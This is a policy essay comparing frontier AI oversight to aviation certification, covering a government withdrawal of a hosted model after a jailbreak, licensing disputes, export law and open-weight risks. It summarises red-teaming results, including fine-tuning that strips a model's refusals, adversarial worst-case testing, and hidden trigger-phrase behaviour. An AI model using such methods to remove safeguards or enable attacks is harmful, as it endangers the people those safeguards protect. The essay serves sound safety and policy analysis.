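Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. But the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

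### Matching each act to a certificate

| Government act | Closest aviation counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered frontier model" finding | Type certificate | It selects a model for scrutiny and does not approve it |
| "Trusted partner" list | Operating certificate | No published test of the partner's competence |
| Bar on foreign nationals | Airman certificate | Nationality is not evidence of skill |
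| June withdrawal | Grounding order | No published finding of an unsafe condition, and no independent board to hear an appeal |
| Anthropic's commitments | A certificate holder's continuing duties | The government negotiated them with one company |
| Testing of GPT-5.6 | Compliance tests for a type certificate | No published requirements to pass |

The "covered frontier model" finding applies to a design, as a type certificate does, but it identifies a model that may be dangerous, whereas a type certificate confirms that an airliner has met the safety standards. The finding is closer to the compute filter in Salvador's scheme, which selects the projects the regulator will examine, except that it is based on direct measurement of a model's abilities.

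Like an operating certificate, the trusted partner list determined which organisations could operate a model. But an airline has to prove its competence to the FAA before it gets its certificate. Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The executive order does not say what a partner must do to qualify, so a bank with a poor security team might be on the list while a better-prepared one was not.

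The bar on foreign nationals applied to users, but it was a poor substitute for a pilot's licence because it would have allowed an American criminal and excluded a Canadian doctor using a hospital's letter-writing system. The host also had to enforce it. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' identities, as Microsoft proposed in 2023 for sensitive uses, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

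Anthropic's commitments are the closest match in the table. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. A type certificate holder must similarly report defects and help correct them, but the FAA's reporting rules are public and apply to every holder. Anthropic agreed its duties privately with the department that had just shut down its product, and those duties extend to future models. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

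### Grounding a hosted model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers by switching off access, and later restore it without delivering anything, because customers did not have the model's weights. The FAA can ground a fleet, but each airline then has to take its aircraft out of service. Recalling a car or a drug is slower still, because the manufacturer must reach people who already have the product.

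A hosted model is easy to withdraw, which makes it tempting to ground one when a smaller restriction would do. An airworthiness directive can limit how operators use an aircraft until they repair it. The equivalent for Fable 5 would have been to block the type of request described in the Amazon report and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic eventually did this with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic needed time to train and test it, so a short suspension might still have been reasonable if the danger was serious.

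A sudden withdrawal has its own risks. If a hospital's letter-writing system had used Fable 5, it would have stopped on a Friday evening without warning, whereas an aircraft under a grounding order can at least finish its flight. The interruption would be inconvenient for letters but could be dangerous in a system that sorts emergency patients. Anthropic's other models remained available, but a hospital could not assume its prompts and filters would work equally well with them. Deployers in high-stakes uses should therefore have a tested replacement ready, and an operating certificate could require one.

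A regulator also needs a rule for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to ground a model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that grounded any model with one would stop almost all releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a severity scale based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do with existing tools?
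- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question, since other models could do the same work. Such a scale would give officials something like aviation's concept of an unsafe condition. But the companies have an interest in a high threshold for withdrawal, so the government should set the threshold itself and publish it.

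### Standards, checks and appeals

An aircraft manufacturer can read the standards its design must meet before applying for certification, but AI developers cannot read the classified test or the framework. Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers might learn from its tasks. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures, the procedure and the consequences of exceeding the threshold.

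The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Aviation does not fully separate these roles either, since the FAA writes safety standards and decides whether a design meets them. But FAA applicants have other protections, because they know the requirements, can produce their own evidence for each one, and can appeal to a separate agency if the FAA later suspends their certificate.

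The lack of an appeal mattered most in June. The FAA can also impose an emergency order immediately, but the certificate holder can have the National Transportation Safety Board review the finding of an emergency within a week. With the same right, Anthropic would have had a ruling from an independent body by 19 June. Instead, it spent 18 days negotiating with the government that had issued the order.

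On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for some of the missing rules. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before acting. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria. The FAA answers most of these questions in advance in its procedures.

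### Was this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government chose the standards, the early users and the time of public release. OpenAI accepted its limits two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the Center considers the framework voluntary "in name only". Critics of the framework include people who otherwise disagree about regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), also describes the executive order as creating a de facto system of compulsory approval.

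When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. Some developers had remained outside the scheme. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still pressing Meta in late June to submit its models for review.

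Both sides cite the executive order's disclaimer, but it is narrower than either suggests. It says the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Center calls the June export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, but Lutnick claimed to be using a different power. By that reasoning, the disclaimer does not protect developers from similar controls in future.

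"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI showed the model to officials, accepted a list of approved users, made changes and released it publicly after government tests. The term fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic released it without needing permission and the government intervened three days later.

Developers also faced some of the burdens of licensing without the protection that a real licence would have given them. Except in an emergency, the FAA must let an airline respond before suspending its certificate. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation gave it no such right. The executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government.

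### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying one to an AI model as new.

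The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires a "release" of the technology, and a person who prompts Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department's earlier opinions on cloud computing treated remote use of software as outside export control. A bill before Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests the existing law does not cover it.

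The department could reply that customers can extract part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

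The order's scope is also hard to justify. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

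The order also relied on a power to control emerging technologies, and the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation process attached to that power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

A court could overturn an order like the one to Anthropic, but a request like the one to OpenAI would be much harder to challenge because the company agreed to it. If judges limited the use of export controls, officials might rely more on private requests, although companies would have less reason to fear refusing them. A formal permit system would need a basis in statute, and the executive order cites none, according to another Just Security article.

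### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the executive order's basic design. The Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check how the NSA evaluates models. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

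This would add expertise and protect the assessments from the companies' influence. It would protect the assessments less from the government's influence, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. Assessors who reported to a different agency or to Congress could more easily say that the NSA was wrong.

The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A rural hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who grants early access to his own party's national committee but not to the other party's.

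Neither change would have given Anthropic a hearing in June. To provide one, the Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It accepts that the government may sometimes need such a power and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of what the Center wants through its time limits on emergency orders and its right to a hearing.

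## What happens to the licensing chain when model weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, alter and run the model without dealing with the developer. A regulator can still supervise the hospitals, banks and hosts that use the model openly, but it can no longer control the model itself, because no company controls every copy.

### Which approvals still work?

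Suppose a regulator approves a model together with its filters, instructions and monitoring, and the developer then publishes the weights. People who download the weights can run the model without any of these. They can also fine-tune the model on their own computers, where nobody can require tests before the new version goes into use.

| Approval | What changes after publication | Whom the regulator can still reach |
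|---|---|---|
| Model design | It describes a version that anyone can alter | The developer, until it publishes |
| Later changes | Nobody needs the developer's service to fine-tune the model | Companies that openly sell altered versions |
| Serving system | Anyone with enough chips can be the host | Commercial hosts |
| Developer's organisation | A suspension can stop the next model but not this one | The developer, if it is within the regulator's jurisdiction |
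| Operating certificate | Hospitals and banks can still be required to hold one | Deployers that work in the open |
| Supervisor's licence | A private user has no employer to check it | Employers and their staff |
| Data centre licence | Small installations fall outside it | Large sites |

A recall order for an open-weight model would reach very few copies. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 because its customers never had the weights. The developer of an open-weight model and platforms such as Hugging Face could stop distributing it, but they couldn't delete the copies people already had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to install it.

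Published weights also have no maintenance record. An aircraft's logbooks pass from owner to owner, so a mechanic can see what earlier owners changed. A model may pass through several fine-tuners, each of whom can rename it and keep no record of the changes.

The surviving approvals are better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse. If a published model tends to recommend dangerous drug doses, many of the patients at risk are in hospitals that a regulator can find and order to stop using it. Criminals don't hold certificates that a regulator could revoke. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can ban one who runs a downloaded model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source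 hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026).

### Aviation's amateur builders and private owners

Published weights are a little like published plans for a home-built aeroplane. US rules let people build an aircraft for their own education or recreation without a type or production certificate, provided they do most of the work themselves. They can alter the design, and the person who drew the plans has no control over the result.

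The FAA still controls each aircraft. The builder must register it and obtain an experimental airworthiness certificate. The pilot needs a licence, and must keep the aircraft within an assigned test area until the pilot has shown that it is controllable. The aircraft may not carry paying passengers. Private owners of factory-built aircraft face lighter rules than airlines, but must still have the aircraft inspected every year.

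These rules work because an aircraft is a single, visible object. It has a registration mark, it needs somewhere to land, and a pilot can fly only one at a time. A person might spend three years building one aeroplane, and a crash would usually kill only a few people. But anyone who downloads a model can run as many copies as their chips allow, with no mark connecting the copies to an owner.

Aviation leaves some aircraft almost entirely outside the licensing chain. A powered ultralight in the United States needs no registration, airworthiness certificate or pilot's licence. It must have only one seat, weigh less than 254 pounds empty and be unable to exceed 55 knots in level flight, and it may not fly over crowded areas. The limits on size and speed restrict the harm it can do even if the pilot is incompetent.

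A regulator could exempt weak open-weight models for the same reason. Unlike an ultralight, however, a model can become much more capable when a user fine-tunes it or gives it new tools. The exemption would be safe only if the model remained weak after people had tried to make it dangerous.

### Do safeguards survive publication?

When a model's weights are published, the filters and monitoring software stay on the developer's computers, and only what training has put into the weights, or kept out of them, goes with the model. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious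 tasks. Of these three protections, only the training would remain in a downloaded copy.

That training was easy to defeat. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the House committees' report contains similar evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report describes an effort that cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

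A test of the released model's refusals is therefore a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI tried a more demanding test in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do:

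1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities remained intact.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or decode a message.
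4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

The altered model became much better at several biology tests, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, neither the altered model nor o3 completed an attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field.

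This is the best available example of a test that fits the risk, although OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also probably underestimated what rival open-weight models could do, because they did not give those models the same dangerous training. The reassuring result applies to a model from 2025. A year later, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself without malicious fine-tuning.

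A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The two-step version of their filter used a program to find documents containing at least two suspicious terms, then a small AI model to select which of those to remove. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

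The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. Good training data would be a larger obstacle, since the experiment's research datasets and their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

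However, filtering had a serious weakness, because a filtered model could still use the information when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. An attacker with a search engine can supply many such documents. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models were small, and the multiple-choice questions tested harmless knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to make a weapon.

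Hacking skill may be harder to filter out, because it depends heavily on general abilities that developers want to keep. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's altered model usually failed at hacking tasks because it managed time poorly, had trouble with tools or gave up too soon, rather than because of anything specific to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

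### How far behind are open-weight models?

Recent estimates put open-weight models months behind closed ones. A regulator could mostly ignore them if the lag were many years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average lag of four months since January.

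The lag varies with the ability measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so estimates based on them may understate the lag. None of these comparisons includes closed developers' unreleased models.

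If a regulator refused to approve a closed model because of its hacking abilities, a foreign developer might publish the weights of a model with similar abilities three to ten months later. The refusal would still give defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that partners with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived five months later.

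### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined three companies as examples:

| Company | Use described in the report |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
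| DoorDash | 25 families of Chinese models in use, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor programming tool | Its own model, Composer 2, uses a Moonshot model as its base |

Chinese models also accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model platform over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. Downloads are a rough measure, since one person can download a model many times or never use it. The committees concede that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can download weights without dealing commercially with their developer. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had not paid a Chinese developer.

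Airbnb runs its models on computers belonging to US-based service providers, so an American regulator could inspect both the deployer and the host, although it would have little power over Alibaba. DoorDash knew which models it had authorised, so a regulator could ask it for the list. But Anysphere's customers learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it. A hospital that bought a product built on an undisclosed model might not know whose defect reports to read.

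The report is weaker as evidence of harm. In the roughly 20 pages that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. Their main concerns were dependence on China, hidden behaviour and the spread of hacking abilities. An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China and perhaps the risk of hidden behaviour, but anyone could still download it and use it for an attack.

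### The case for openness

Independent research depends heavily on access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues needed to control the training data and alter the finished models, which they could not have done through a company's chatbot. They published the models so that others could repeat the work. Gao and colleagues needed Meta's published weights to show that some hosts were serving altered versions of Llama. A researcher who studies a hosted model can usually see only its answers, and the developer may change the model during the study or forbid certain tests.

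Open weights also increase competition. If several hosts can serve the same model, customers can choose on price, speed or security. A small company can adapt an existing model without spending millions of dollars to train one. The House chairmen acknowledged in a July 2026 letter to DoorDash about the use of Chinese AI that companies may choose Chinese open-weight models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise. Closed developers have to consider that alternative when they set their prices.

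Publishing weights can also protect privacy. A hospital could run its letter-writing system on its own computers without patient records leaving the building. With a closed model, it would usually have to send the records to a host and rely on a contract and the host's security. The same applies to lawyers, journalists and governments that don't want a foreign company to see their questions.

Publishing weights also gives a few companies and governments less power. A closed developer can raise its prices, withdraw a model or decide which subjects the model will discuss. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost it within hours. A hospital with a downloaded model could have kept using it. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its country's most advanced models, but it could not take back copies people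 had already downloaded. Being unable to recall a model is dangerous when the model is unsafe, but it also protects users from recalls made for bad reasons.

These benefits have limits. An inspector cannot tell from the weights what data a developer used, and may not find behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase. Many organisations lack the chips to run the largest models, so they still depend on a host. Some licences also restrict use. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls Moonshot's licence for that model restrictive. Closed developers could provide some of the same benefits by giving researchers supervised access to weights or by installing models on a hospital's own secure computers, but they would still choose who got access.

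Most of the benefits of publishing weights come from models that could not help cause a catastrophe, even after malicious fine-tuning. For these models, the case for publication is much stronger than the case for a licence. People can more reasonably disagree about models near the frontier, where supporters of openness fear concentrated power and opponents fear an irreversible mistake. A regulator should therefore base any restriction on what a model can do after it has been altered, rather than treat every open-weight model as dangerous.

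### A stricter test before publication

Because publication is permanent, a regulator could approve it separately from release on a hosted service. The regulator could base its test on the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune the model in each dangerous field, give it search and other tools, and test the strongest version. It should leave a safety margin for better methods that attackers will discover later.

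The developer could offer the model on its own service first and publish the weights after some weeks of use. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Twelve days is long enough to find obvious faults but probably too short to discover the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the model.

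The regulator would also have to choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI gave weight to whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than open-weight models already available. This makes sense for a single release, because blocking a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally dangerous one. But it sets no limit on how much danger can increase over a series of releases. If each model were allowed to score three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the absolute level of danger too.

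Imitating an attacker in such tests can cost millions of dollars, which a company with OpenAI's resources can afford but a university cannot. The regulator could run the tests itself, or exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already public. A harder problem is that a developer in another country can publish weights without permission. If only American developers had to pass the tests, American companies might use even more Chinese models.

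### Exemptions, hosts and bans

The European Union's AI Act gives open-source developers a partial exemption. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's structure and use, doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Its duties on copyright and training data remain, and the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require some users to negotiate a separate commercial agreement. The House committees report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate such an agreement.

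The exemption keeps costs low for developers of modest models and reserves the stricter duties for powerful ones. A provider can assess a model's risks and test it before publication, but it can't fulfil its duties to monitor a copy on a private computer or correct one after a serious incident. Under the exemption, a company that deploys a modest open-weight model may also receive less documentation than it would for a closed one, so it has to do more of its own testing.

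Licences for large hosts would recover some control after publication. A licensed host could keep safety filters running, check the identity of customers who want hacking tools and stop serving a defective model when the regulator ordered it to. The size of the best open-weight models helps, because few people can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a host stores each one in half a byte:

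- **Memory for the weights:** 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.
- **Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each:** 1,400 ÷ 80 = at least 18.
- **Rent at $2 per chip per hour:** 18 × 24 × $2 = about $860 a day.

This is too much equipment for a hobbyist but affordable for a criminal group. As with data centre licences, a rule that covered such small rentals would burden ordinary businesses, while a looser one would let attackers run the model themselves. Host licences would therefore help mainly with accidents and careless misuse, and their cost could push small hosts out of the market.

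The House chairmen prefer to restrict models by country of origin. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components in a product. Some government departments had already banned Chinese models by mid-2026, but private companies could use them, according to a CNBC report carried by Slashdot.

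A procurement ban can reduce dependence and the risk of hidden behaviour in government systems. It is also easier to enforce than a general import ban, because a government can require its contractors to disclose their models, whereas border officers can't stop downloads. But it would not affect an attacker, and it would be expensive for some companies. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

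The ban would work better if buyers had good alternatives. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Each new American model would still need the same test for dangerous abilities before publication.

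### Defences that work whatever the source

Some defences don't require anyone to know which model an attacker used. A software company that repairs a vulnerability protects its customers from closed models, open models and human hackers. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous viruses, whoever designed them. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in these protections. They think even small open-weight models may reach the High risk level if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

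Delivering security fixes quickly is becoming more important. Attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it corrects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Software companies could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and defenders can use the same open-weight models to look for weaknesses first.

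People who had no part in publishing the model have to pay for these defences. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a software fix before installing it on a scanner or drug pump, and the manufacturer may no longer support older equipment. Governments would have to pay for some of this work, especially in small hospitals and water companies that cannot afford security staff.
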